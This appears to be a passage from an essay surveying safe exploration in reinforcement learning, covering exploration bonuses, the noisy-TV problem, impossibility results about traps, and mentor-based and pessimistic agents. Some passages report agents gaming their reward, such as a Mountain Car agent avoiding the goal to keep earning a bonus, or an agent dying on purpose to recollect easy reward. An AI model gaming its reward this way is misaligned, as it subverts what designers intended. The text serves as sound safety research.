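The simplest way to make an agent try things is to choose some of its actions at random. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, 2017) calls this *dithering* and describes it as the most widely used approach. With ε-greedy exploration and ε = 0.1, the two-button agent presses a random button in one episode out of ten. Half of those presses land on the untried button, so the agent takes 20 episodes on average to find out what it does. *Boltzmann exploration* is a variant in which the agent chooses actions more often when they look better.

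Dithering works badly when a discovery takes many correct steps in a row. *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014) illustrates this with a long chain of states where the agent can step left or right. Suppose an episode lasts 20 steps and the agent finds a reward only if it steps right every time. An agent that moves at random succeeds with probability (1/2)²⁰, or about once in a million episodes. If there is also a small reward at the left end, an ε-greedy agent soon learns to prefer going left. With ε = 0.1, it then steps right only 5% of the time, and its chance of stepping right 20 times in a row is about 1 in 10²⁶.

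An agent that kept heading for unvisited states could reach the end of the chain in its first episode, once it knew which action moved it right. Random steps fail because they undo one another. Osband calls the alternative *deep exploration*, and according to the 2014 paper, efficient exploration has to aim at informative actions and stay consistent over many steps.

In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a well-known practical case, rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Burda, Edwards and colleagues report in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) that a random player finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million.

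An agent that explores at random also ignores danger. Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, warn that such an agent may select the same unsafe action repeatedly, which matters especially for robots. Hubinger was less concerned about ε-greedy exploration, arguing that if the policy is safe without the random actions, engineers only need an environment in which random actions are safe on average. Shah replied that machine-learning researchers usually want an agent that makes no mistakes even by accident, and a random action can still lead it into a trap.

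### Bonuses for variety, novelty and surprise

The other main approach is the exploration bonus. Designers have tried many kinds, which differ in what they reward.

An *entropy bonus* rewards a policy for spreading its choices over many actions. If p(a) is the probability of action a, the entropy is

H = −Σₐ p(a) log p(a)

If the designer adds half the entropy to the return in the two-button problem, the best policy presses the untried button 31% of the time instead of never. If the button turns out to give no reward, the best policy still presses it 12% of the time, because the bonus rewards varied behaviour even when there is nothing left to learn. Lidayan and colleagues saw this in a test with 100 levers, one of which gave 10 points. Their agent found the right lever but kept switching to others to collect the entropy bonus. They also describe how such a bonus could lead a robot to destroy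 itself, if overextending its joints added enough variety to outweigh the penalty for the damage.

A *count-based bonus* rewards the agent for reaching rarely visited states. The bonus is often a fixed amount divided by √n, where n is the number of visits, including the current one. If the fixed amount is 0.5, the first press of the untried button earns a bonus of 0.5, which is enough to make the agent try it. If the button gives no reward of its own, a second press would earn only 0.35 in total, so the agent goes back to the known button. In a game played from camera images, the agent rarely sees exactly the same image twice, so researchers use *pseudo-counts*, which estimate how often the agent has seen something similar.

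With a *prediction-error bonus*, the agent trains a model to predict what it will observe next and receives a bonus whenever the model is wrong. *Random network distillation* instead trains a neural network to predict the output of a second network, which has fixed random weights and turns each observation into a list of numbers. The first network trains on the observations the agent has collected. The bonus is the squared difference between the two networks' outputs, which is large for unfamiliar observations and shrinks as they become familiar. Burda and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits and found that the error on a digit fell as they put more examples of it into the training set.

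Under *optimism*, the agent treats an uncertain action as though its value were near the top of the plausible range, so it explores without a separate measure of novelty. It values the untried button at 3 points and presses it. In a related method, *posterior sampling*, the agent draws one possible environment at random from its beliefs and acts for a whole episode as if that environment were real. In the two-button problem, the untried button pays 3 points in one draw in five, so the agent presses it with probability 0.2 in each episode until it learns what the button pays. If the button destroys the agent half the time, the agent still presses it with probability 0.2, and has a 99% chance of pressing it within 20 episodes. Both methods direct exploration well when mistakes are temporary, but neither weighs the loss of all later rewards against what the agent might learn.

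Burda and colleagues tested random network distillation on six Atari games with rare rewards. They compared it with two versions of the same training algorithm, one without a bonus and one with a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation.

| Game | No bonus | Next-observation error | Random network distillation | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
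| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |

The results support Hubinger's claim in some games but not all. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Private Eye* and *Venture*, the agent did far better with random network distillation than without a bonus. On *Gravitar* and *Solaris* the bonus made little difference, and on *Pitfall!* no version of the agent found any positive reward. Whether designers need to reward exploration separately therefore depends on how much reward the agent can find through ordinary randomness. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) found that ε-greedy exploration did poorly on *Montezuma's Revenge*, while several bonuses consistently brought agents to 2,500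 points. Burda and colleagues note, however, that other training methods reliably reach about 2,500 points without any special exploration.

The exploration bonus also fails to produce long-range planning. The first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. The last room lies behind two locked doors, so the player has to save two keys by leaving two easier doors shut. Opening the easier doors brings an immediate reward, and the bonus for saving the keys was too small to outweigh it. The agent found the right strategy only rarely, by accident.

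Shah counts entropy bonuses and random network distillation as exploration by a human-designed algorithm, as he does ε-greedy exploration. Hubinger thinks bonuses raise a further difficulty. An engineer can switch off an ε-greedy agent's random actions and examine the policy underneath. Training with a bonus produces a single policy that has learned both to explore and to pursue the task, so engineers can't first establish that the policy is safe and then deal with the exploration.

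### The noisy television

A bonus for surprise fails when part of the world stays surprising for ever. Suppose an agent tries to predict the toss of a fair coin, with heads counting as 1 and tails as 0. Its best forecast is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on every toss, however many it has watched. In a corridor, the error falls towards zero as the agent learns what the corridor looks like, so an agent that maximises the bonus will end up watching the coin. Researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*, after a thought experiment in which an agent gets stuck in front of a screen of random static.

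Burda and colleagues trained agents on a version of *Montezuma's Revenge* that sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random. An agent with a bonus for failing to predict the next observation learned to move back and forth across the boundary between two rooms. It could never tell whether its next step would take it across, so the bonus never ran out. This agent averaged 400 points, against 2,497 for the one with no bonus.

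A prediction can be wrong for several reasons. The model may have seen too few examples, the outcome may be random, the model may be too simple or lack necessary information, or training may have failed to find a good fit. Only errors that come from too few examples mean that the agent has something to learn.

*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes several attempts to deal with this. An early one rewarded the agent for reducing its prediction error over time. Static never becomes more predictable, so the agent gets no reward for watching it, but Burda and colleagues say the method takes too much computation to use on a large scale. Another attempt limited the predictions to things the agent can affect. The agent then earns no bonus for watching a television that changes by itself, but it does earn one if it has a remote control,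 because its button presses cause the random changes. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this weakness in a 3D maze with a television the agent could control.

In random network distillation, random outcomes don't cause prediction errors, because the correct answer for each observation never changes. The predictor can eventually learn every picture on a television that shuffles a limited set. Lidayan and colleagues point out that a television with an endless supply of new pictures would still hold the agent's attention, since every picture really is new. Counting visits has the same weakness. Novelty and surprise are substitutes for the value of information, and in this case they stay high even though the information is useless to the agent.

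### Bonuses and danger

Exploration bonuses can also make an agent less careful about its own survival. Burda and colleagues had to decide whether the bonus should stop counting when the player dies. In their example, Alice attempts a difficult manoeuvre to reach what she suspects is a secret room. If she dies, the only penalty is the tedium of starting the game again. An agent whose return ended at death would treat dying as the loss of all future discoveries, and might be too cautious to try.

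They therefore let the bonus add up across episodes, so that novelty found after a restart still counted. When they trained agents on the bonus alone, this version explored the most, and one run found 21 of the 24 rooms on the first level. They counted the game's own score only within each episode, because otherwise an agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and do it again.

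In the curiosity study, where the agents had no other reward, this made death a transition like any other, "to be avoided only if it is boring". The agents still learned to stay alive, because dying sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. But if the restart had led somewhere new each time, the same bonus would have rewarded them for dying.

The agent trained with random network distillation also sought out danger. Once it had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull, passed between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that this may be because dangerous situations are hard to reach and so are rare in the agent's experience, which makes the bonus for them larger. This behaviour is harmless in a video game, but in a factory it could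 lead a robot into the unusual situations its operators have worked hardest to prevent.

Some designers also encourage caution by adding a penalty for surprise, which makes the agent prefer predictable situations. Lidayan and colleagues say this makes sense for a driverless car, because driving near erratic cars is dangerous, and the penalty can keep the car away from them before it has had an accident to learn from. But the penalty might also send the car on a long detour round Times Square, where the changing advertisements are unpredictable but harmless. In a safe environment, an agent with such a penalty may stare at a blank wall instead of exploring. Like the bonus for novelty, the penalty works only where surprise is a good guide to what the designer cares about.

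### One long process

One commenter on Hubinger's post doubted that the two kinds of exploration needed separate treatment. The commenter suggested treating the whole series of episodes as a single decision process and judging the learning algorithm by its *regret*, the reward it loses compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start. On this view, safe exploration has the same goal as learning in general, because if a catastrophe would dominate the total regret, an algorithm with low regret has to avoid catastrophes while still gathering information that helps later.

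In the two-button problem, for example, an agent that knew what both buttons did would average 1.4 points per episode, or 140 over 100 episodes.

| Chance of destruction | Regret if the agent never tries | Regret if it tries once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 10.7 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 50.3 |

An agent that minimises its expected regret tries the button when d is 0 or 0.1 and leaves it alone when d is 0.5. It needs no bonus for exploring or penalty for danger, because expected regret accounts for both. The Bayes-adaptive approach uses the same idea.

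Hubinger's argument is about what current algorithms reward, so the commenter's view does not refute it. The regret calculation covers all 100 episodes, whereas standard training adds up the reward within one. Shah similarly wrote that exploration across episodes would arise naturally if somebody applied an algorithm that planned across episodes, but that applying one would be "quite a weird thing to do". The regret view also leaves the designer with a hard problem, because with d at 0.1 or 0.5 the agent's regret keeps growing with the number of episodes whether or not it tries the button. The agent can choose the smaller loss only if it has a good estimate of d before it presses.

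Alex Ray, who worked on Safety Gym and comments on the forum as Aray, expected the distinction to disappear. He predicted, weakly by his own account, that episode boundaries would become obsolete, since humans learn without them. He was more interested in how quickly agents learn. He joked that agents trained with current methods learn not to run into a wall by running into it millions of times. An agent that learned from fewer examples would therefore also do less damage. He also doubted that there is a sharp line between accidents and everything else. Engineers want a robot arm to avoid accidents such as crashing into a table, but they would also like it to avoid movements that wear out its joints.

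Hubinger agreed that the two kinds of exploration would merge, and said he had perhaps overemphasized the distinction. He still worried that agents that had learned the wrong goal would explore only in ways that served it. Another reply in the thread defended the distinction on the grounds that training rewards some exploration and not the rest in every deep reinforcement-learning algorithm that its author knew of. The end of the episode currently separates the two, but even without episodes we could still ask whether the training procedure rewards a given piece of exploration.

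This reply identifies the part of Hubinger's argument that holds up better. The caterpillar in the example has only one long life, yet a certainty-equivalent learner still stays on the weed because it calculates as if it will not learn. Removing the episode boundary extends the period over which rewards count, but does not by itself make an algorithm take its own future learning into account.

Hubinger concluded from his argument that "safe exploration" should mean improving exploration across episodes rather than avoiding accidental mistakes. Shah also questioned this definition, and asked for a situation that fit one definition but not the other. Hubinger gave none, because he doubted that "accidental mistake" had a clear meaning.

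### Bonuses that leave the best behaviour unchanged

Many of the failures above occur because the agent maximises the sum of the task's reward and the bonus, and the behaviour that maximises this sum may be bad at the task. Lidayan and colleagues looked for bonuses that avoid this problem. Their solution extends a 1999 result by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell on *potential-based* rewards.

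The designer first chooses a *potential*, φ (phi), which gives a number to everything the agent has experienced so far. It might be the number of different levers the agent has tried. If hₜ is the agent's history up to step t, the bonus is

F(hₜ) = γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁)

With γ = 1, the bonus is simply the change in the potential. The agent earns something for trying a new lever and nothing for pulling an old one. When we add up the discounted bonuses over a long run, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

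(γφ₁ − φ₀) + γ(γφ₂ − φ₁) + γ²(γφ₃ − φ₂) + … = −φ₀

When the bonuses are summed, everything cancels except the potential at the start, which is the same whatever the agent does. The bonus affects the timing of the agent's reward, but it adds the same total to every course of action, so it cannot change which is best.

The cancellation gives the strongest result in *meta-reinforcement learning*, where an outer training procedure trains a policy with memory over many environments so that the policy learns how to learn in a new one. Lidayan and colleagues prove that a bonus of this form never changes which learning strategy is best, and that any other bonus makes a worse strategy look best in at least one problem.

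Their test used two slot machines, one paying out 90% of the time and the other 10%. The policy had ten pulls to find the better one and use it. Without a bonus, early policies switched between the machines too much, and training corrected this slowly. The researchers then set the potential to the number of pulls on whichever machine had paid out first. The policy learned to settle on one machine sooner and still ended up with the best strategy. When they gave the same number directly as a bonus, the policy learned to stick with the first machine that paid, even if it was the worse one and had paid by luck. In this case the useful bonus discouraged exploration, because the untrained policy was exploring too much.

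In ordinary reinforcement learning, where training produces a policy for one environment, the guarantee is weaker. The sum now runs over a single episode, so the potential at the end of the episode does not cancel, and the agent can still influence it. Lidayan and colleagues therefore require that the potential never falls during training and never exceeds some limit. This means it must eventually almost stop rising. After that, the bonus gives any policy at most a tiny advantage, so the policy that maximises the combined reward is close to the best policy for the task. The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes.

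They tested this in *Mountain Car*, a standard problem in which a weak car has to reach a flag at the top of a hill. The car loses a point at every step until it arrives, and it can only build up enough speed by first driving up the opposite slope. The obvious bonus rewards the car for its distance from the bottom of the valley. With this bonus, the car soon learned to get further up, but then it learned to avoid the flag so that it could keep receiving the bonus. Using the current distance as a potential removed the incentive to avoid the flag but did not help the car learn. The researchers then used the greatest distance the car had reached so far in training, smoothed so that it rose gradually. This potential can only go up, and the hills limit how high it gets. With it, the car reached the flag sooner than without a bonus and kept doing so.

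The same approach deals with the noisy television. In a small test environment, a large enough ordinary prediction-error bonus led the agent to watch television instead of collecting the reward. Lidayan and colleagues replaced the bonus with two potentials. One measured how unfamiliar the current state was to a model that stayed fixed within each episode, and the other measured the best accuracy the agent's predictions had reached on a fixed set of examples. Watching static cannot keep improving that accuracy, and the agent learned to collect the reward faster than it did with no bonus.

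Neither theorem limits the harm an agent does while it learns, because both describe only the behaviour that is best under the combined reward. The tests don't provide evidence about this harm either, since nothing in the slot machines, the levers, the television or the valley could injure the agent.

The bonus of 0.5 in the two-button problem shows how much harm is possible under the guarantee. We can write it as a potential-based bonus with γ = 1 by setting the potential to half the number of different buttons the agent has pressed. This potential never falls and never exceeds 1, so it meets the conditions of the theorem for ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent collects the bonus once. With d = 0.5, it survives half the time, and if it survives, it presses the better button in every later episode.

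## The view that safe learning needs knowledge from outside

The agent with two buttons could weigh the untried one only if it had an estimate of how likely that button was to destroy it. Many agents start without such an estimate. On the third view, neither planning nor curiosity can make up for this, because the agent would have to take the fatal action to learn that it is fatal.

### Two doors

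*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls the simplest case the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent stands in front of two doors that look the same. Behind one it will earn a high reward forever, say 1 point per step, and behind the other it will earn nothing. It can't go back through either door.

Let p be the probability that the agent takes the left door. Over T steps, its expected regret is (1 − p)T if the reward is on the left and pT if it is on the right. These add up to T for any p, so in at least one of the two worlds the expected regret is at least T/2, which is 500 points over 1,000 steps. An agent that waits outside loses one point per step in both worlds.

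An exploration bonus doesn't help, because both doors are equally new. Planning over the agent's whole life doesn't help either, because both plans have the same expected return if the agent has no reason to favour one door. The agent learns which world it is in only after it can no longer use the information.

Theorists usually say an algorithm has learned its environment if its regret is *sublinear*, meaning that it grows more slowly than time. If regret after T steps is √T, for instance, the algorithm has lost 100 points after 10,000 steps, or 0.01 per step, and the loss per step keeps shrinking. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a pair of environments like the two doors. In one, action a always earns a point and action b leads to a state with no reward and no exit. In the other, the actions are swapped. No algorithm can learn both, because its regret will be proportional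 to time in at least one of them.

### Why complete curiosity is fatal

Regret is a demanding standard, since it compares the agent with one that knew the environment from the start. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, use a much weaker standard and show that it is already too much to ask for. They compare the agent's *value*, its expected future reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with the highest value that any policy could have from the same point. If hₜ is everything that has happened up to step t, the gap is

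V*(hₜ) − V(hₜ)

An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if this gap shrinks to zero, with probability 1, in every computable environment, which roughly means every world that a computer program could simulate. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average of the gap over all steps so far shrinks to zero. Both definitions measure only how well the agent does from where it is now, so an agent behind the wrong door counts as optimal, because no policy could do better there.

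The theorem's one formal assumption, "No Heaven", is that the agent's value in the true environment never approaches the maximum, so the agent cannot settle into near-perfect reward forever. Under that assumption, with probability 1, every event, including the agent's destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent.

An event remains accessible if a recognisable situation keeps coming up in which some fixed course of action, lasting a fixed number of steps, would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε. If destruction remains accessible, the agent will be destroyed.

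The proof first shows that such an agent must try everything infinitely often. An agent might jump off a certain ledge 20 times and then never again, although it keeps coming back to the ledge. Another computable world matches the real one until the 21st jump, which brings maximal reward forever. The agent's observations would be the same in both worlds, so it would also stop at 20 jumps in the other world and miss that reward every time it passed the ledge. It would then not be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, which contradicts the assumption.

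If each attempt destroys the agent with probability at least ε, it survives n attempts with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is 1%, the chance of survival is below 0.7% after 500 attempts, and it tends to zero as the attempts continue. One of the paper's authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, accepting that he might miss out on flying for the rest of his life.

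Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave the meaning of "destroyed" open. The theorem holds whether it means that all later rewards are zero or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. "Incapacitated" means that destruction has become inaccessible, so the agent no longer gets recurring chances to cause it. They argue that a person or an autopilot in that position has lost much of its power to act, although a chess program would have lost nothing. The formal condition would also hold for a robot in a hall whose operators had removed every hazard, so "incapacitated" is the right word only for agents whose work gives them power over dangerous things. For weakly optimal agents, the result is slightly weaker. Either the event happens, or the chances to cause it become too rare to make up a steady share of the agent's time.

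The theorem does not establish how soon the agent dies. It also doesn't apply directly to most agents in use, because simple methods such as ε-greedy exploration are not asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. That doesn't make those agents safer, since, as Kosoy points out, algorithms with a phase of random exploration eventually enter every trap they encounter.

### Agents that stop exploring

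The theorem does not apply to a Bayes-optimal agent, because such an agent is not asymptotically optimal. It may permanently stop exploring once it no longer expects to gain from it.

Cohen and colleagues work through an example with two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. The first action always pays 0.5. The second pays nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent gives a probability of one half to its never paying at all. At the start, there is a 25% chance that the second action already pays. If the agent tries it once and goes back to the first action when it fails, the expected value is

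0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

This is better than the 0.5 from never trying, so the agent explores. If it tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that the action will never give a reward. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent stops trying.

If the second action does start to give reward at step 150, this agent will never find out and will keep getting half the reward it could, because it is allowed to leave some actions that might be dangerous untested. Its safety also depends entirely on its prior, and a Bayes-optimal agent with even odds on the two doors still walks through one of them.

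### Resets and ways back

Most guarantees in reinforcement learning assume that traps don't exist. One common assumption is that the environment resets after each episode. If the two-door agent went back to the start every ten steps, it could try the left door once, lose at most 10 points, and choose correctly in every later episode, so its total regret would never exceed 10, however long it ran.

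Another assumption is that the agent can reach every state from every other state. Researchers call such environments *communicating* or, in a stricter sense, *ergodic*. The empty room would then have an exit, and a mistake would lose only the points the agent could have earned while finding its way out. Some analyses instead redefine regret to take the agent's earlier mistakes as given and measure only whether it has done as well as possible since. Plaut and colleagues note that an agent that has entered Hell counts as a success by that measure.

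The assumption that every mistake is reversible is true for training in a simulator or a video game, because either can be reset. Kosoy objects to relying on it for surgery, rescue work or a spacecraft, where a simulation may miss details of the physical world. Cohen and colleagues add that this assumption fails differently from most simplifications. An algorithm designed for one kind of random noise often does only slightly worse with another, but one that assumes every mistake is reversible may fail catastrophically because it disregards the irreversible ones. They compare the assumption to the way parents arrange a small child's surroundings so that the child may break an arm but not its neck.

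Liaw and Plaut (2025) acknowledge in *Learning When Not to Learn* that Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel drew attention to this reliance on resets and reachability in 2012. One way to explore without the assumption is to take only actions from which the agent can probably return to where it was. The agent then needs some idea of where an action leads before taking it. Without that knowledge, an agent in front of the two doors would have to stay outside.

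### Letting an adviser take the first step

Michael Cohen advised that an agent should let someone trustworthy explore instead of exploring itself. Several researchers have turned this idea into algorithms with proofs. In Kosoy's version, the agent can hand any single decision to an adviser and then see which action the adviser takes and what happens.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses. Each describes how the environment works and how the adviser behaves in it, and one of them is true. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and, for a stretch of time, follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks all the hypotheses it has not yet discarded. If the adviser would never take that action under even one of them, the agent lets the adviser decide. After every step, it updates its beliefs and discards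 hypotheses that have become too unlikely.

In the two-door problem, the agent might hold one hypothesis in which the reward is on the left and the adviser goes left, and another in which the reward is on the right and the adviser goes right. Neither door passes the check, so the agent asks the adviser, who goes through the correct door. The agent avoids the trap with one request.

The guarantee depends on how far ahead the agent looks, measured by H = 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of future steps that matter to it. Regret grows at most in proportion to H^(3/4), and the number of requests at most in proportion to H^(1/4). Leaving out constant factors, the bounds are 1,000 points of regret and 10 requests for a horizon of 10,000 steps, and a million points and 100 requests for a horizon of 100 million. The bound on loss per step therefore falls from 0.1 to 0.01. However, the constants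 are not small, and both bounds also grow roughly as the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, so 1,000 hypotheses multiply them by more than 30,000.

The proof's main assumptions are about the adviser, who must never take an action that destroys long-term value and must have at least a small probability of taking the best action in every state. The adviser can otherwise be quite bad. Where no action is dangerous, even an adviser who chooses at random qualifies, and the agent eventually far outperforms the adviser. The proof also assumes that there are finitely many states and that the agent can observe them directly.

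### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

A robot with a camera never sees the same picture twice, so it cannot learn what a mentor would do in each state separately. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore let the agent apply what it learns to similar situations. In each round, the agent sees an input of n numbers and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities over all T rounds. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds, so its total extra risk compared with the mentor's has to go to zero as T grows, and a low average risk is not enough.

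The assumption that makes this possible is *local generalisation*. If the mentor's action is safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

Here x and x′ are two situations, m(x) is the mentor's action in x, μ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, and L is the limit on how fast the safety of a borrowed action can fall as the distance between the situations grows.

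Even with this assumption, having a mentor does not guarantee safety. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. They divide the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action, and knowing the safe action in one section does not help the agent in the others. If there are far more sections than requests for help, the agent has to guess in most of them. Local generalisation keeps the risk from each wrong guess small, but over many rounds a catastrophe becomes nearly certain.

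The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy comes from a known set of policies that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations to which the policies in the set can assign two actions in every possible combination. The rule "brake if the obstacle is closer than some distance" has a VC dimension of 1, because no choice of distance makes the robot brake for the farther of two obstacles but not the nearer. If the VC dimension is finite and the inputs are not too concentrated in a few places, the agent can use a standard learning algorithm to predict the mentor's action. It follows the prediction if it has seen the mentor take that action in a similar situation, and otherwise asks the mentor.

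The extra risk is then at most of the order of T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of requests is of the order of T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), leaving out constants and logarithms. Over a million rounds, if one number describes each input, this means about 1% extra risk and requests in about 10% of rounds. With ten numbers, the extra risk is about 52%, with requests in about 72% of rounds. A camera image consists of millions of numbers, so the guarantee would be useful only with a far more compact description of what the robot sees.

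The 2025 paper extends the method from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in an environment with irreversible changes, infinitely many possible states and no resets. Plaut and colleagues compare the total rewards the agent and the mentor would earn from the same starting point. The agent can earn less because it reaches worse states than the mentor or because it acts worse in the states it reaches. They show that an algorithm that reliably avoids catastrophe, in the earlier sense, limits both losses. Its regret is at most T + 1 times its total extra risk. Because that risk shrinks as T grows, the regret is sublinear.

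Both the regret and the number of requests are now of the order of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, over a million steps the agent makes requests in about 3% of steps when n is 1 and 53% when n is 10. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a regret bound of 0.53 per step guarantees very little. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a state is, which remains an open research problem, and it assumes that the agent can observe the whole state. The delivery robot at the blind corner can't do that, because two corridors that look identical to its camera may differ in whether somebody is coming.

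### Caution without a mentor

Liaw and Plaut study an agent that has nobody to ask. It already has a policy that works in familiar situations, and it can also *abstain*, which always earns zero. Following the policy earns at most 1 point but can lose any amount. Nearby situations have similar rewards, so the possible loss grows with distance from the situations the agent knows.

They prove that an agent following its policy in the first round regardless of what it sees can have an infinite expected loss if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. They also prove that no algorithm can achieve sublinear regret if every situation is far from familiar, because the agent has no safe place to start learning. Between these extremes, their algorithm abstains outside a trusted region around the familiar cases. Inside the region, it follows the policy until the evidence shows that acting does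 harm, and then abstains there too. Its regret is sublinear when situations arrive independently from one fixed distribution, although the bound again becomes much worse as n grows.

This agent needs no help while it learns, but its designer has supplied a good starting policy and an action that is always safe. A robot in an empty corridor can always stop safely, but a car in the fast lane of a motorway may have no such action.

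### Planning for the worst

An agent that leaves its exploration to a mentor can still destroy itself when it acts on its own. Cohen and colleagues accept this about Mentee, an agent they designed in response to their theorem. Mentee hands control to a mentor when it expects to learn enough from watching, and otherwise maximises expected reward. Nothing in its design stops it from causing a disaster that it considers unlikely. They tested it on a 10 × 10 grid where each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave −30 points per step for ever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the mentor and handed over control in only about 7% of steps. It also earned more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

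*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) deals with that case by changing what the agent maximises. The agent ranks its models of the world by probability and adds them to a set, most probable first, until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected return across that set.

Suppose a robot can cross an unfinished floor, worth 0.9 if it holds, or take a corridor, worth 0.6 if it holds. A route that collapses is worth zero. The robot gives 90% probability to a model in which both routes hold, 8% to one in which only the floor collapses, and 2% to one in which both collapse. If it maximises the average value, it will cross the floor, which is worth 0.81 on average, compared with 0.59 for the corridor.

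| β | Models considered | Worst case on the floor | Worst case in the corridor | Choice without a mentor's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | Both sound | 0.9 | 0.6 | Cross the floor |
| 0.95 | Both sound; floor collapses | 0 | 0.6 | Take the corridor |
| 0.99 | All three | 0 | 0 | None: ask the mentor |

The agent always asks the mentor when its worst case is zero whatever it does. At other times, it draws a world-model and a model of the mentor from its beliefs. It asks when the mentor's value in that world exceeds the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin. At β = 0.95, for example, it might draw the model in which the floor holds and a mentor who would cross it. The mentor's value is then 0.9 and the agent's worst case is 0.6, so the agent asks when the random margin is below 0.3.

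In the long run, the agent does at least as well as its mentor, and the probability that it asks the mentor goes to zero. The safety result is that, for any event in a class the designers choose, they can make the agent pessimistic enough that its chance of ever being the first to cause the event is as small as they like. They don't need to be able to describe the event, and the mentor may still cause it.

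Like the guarantees for Mentee, these results cover worlds whose rules change and worlds where what happens next depends on the whole history. Cohen and Hutter give up tractability for this generality, because the agent must maintain beliefs over an enormous set of models, which must include the true world. The threshold must also be chosen carefully, since too much pessimism leaves an agent unable to act by itself. They cite a 2003 experiment by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

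### How much the helper must know

None of these mentors has to be an expert. Kosoy's adviser must be safe but needs to be right only occasionally, and Mentee's mentor on the grid knew only where the traps were. Plaut and colleagues allow any mentor, but promise only that the agent will do about as well as the mentor. If the mentor regularly crashes, an agent that matches it will crash too. The 2024 paper suggests that where no nearly safe mentor exists, it may be better not to use the system at all.

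An agent that leaves unfamiliar actions to a mentor only needs the mentor to behave safely, but one that acts first and relies on being stopped needs a mentor who can predict harm. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor who watches the agent and intervenes could miss a dangerous sequence of actions that the same mentor would never have produced. For example, a person may drive safely for years by staying on ordinary roads, without being able to recognise an unusual sequence of steering commands that would overturn the car.

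### Whether a good prior counts

Defenders of the first view can reply that a Bayes-optimal agent doesn't need a mentor if it has a good prior. If it begins 99% sure that the reward is on the left, and agents with such a prior are right 99% of the time, its average regret in the two-door problem falls from half the possible reward to 1% of it. This is consistent with Kosoy's account, in which the problem of traps cannot be solved without prior knowledge, and people already have that knowledge for any task they can do themselves. The difficulty is transferring it to the algorithm. Designers can write it down formally or put a person in the loop, and she prefers the second because much of what people know is intuitive and hard to formalise.

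A prior that steers the agent away from the wrong door therefore counts as outside knowledge, in the sense that the agent could not have got it by trying the doors. If so, the first and third views largely agree about the mathematics but differ over whether anyone can write an adequate prior. A mentor does not remove that difficulty, because an agent without some prior structure cannot tell when to ask. Kosoy's agent needs a list of hypotheses that includes the truth, Cohen and Hutter's needs a set of models that includes the true world, and Plaut and colleagues' needs a set of policies and a measure of similarity.

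The impossibility results also concern worst-case guarantees, where nothing distinguishes a fatal action from a harmless one. Many real dangers give some warning. Plaut and colleagues say their model doesn't capture learning from such warnings, as when a person becomes more careful with food after surviving serious food poisoning. Liaw and Plaut's agent comes closer, since it can use small losses near the edge of its trusted region as evidence of larger ones beyond it. But it can do this only because its designers assumed that rewards change gradually, and it would have no warning of a danger that began abruptly.

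## Does the benefit of looking first fall within what is rewarded?

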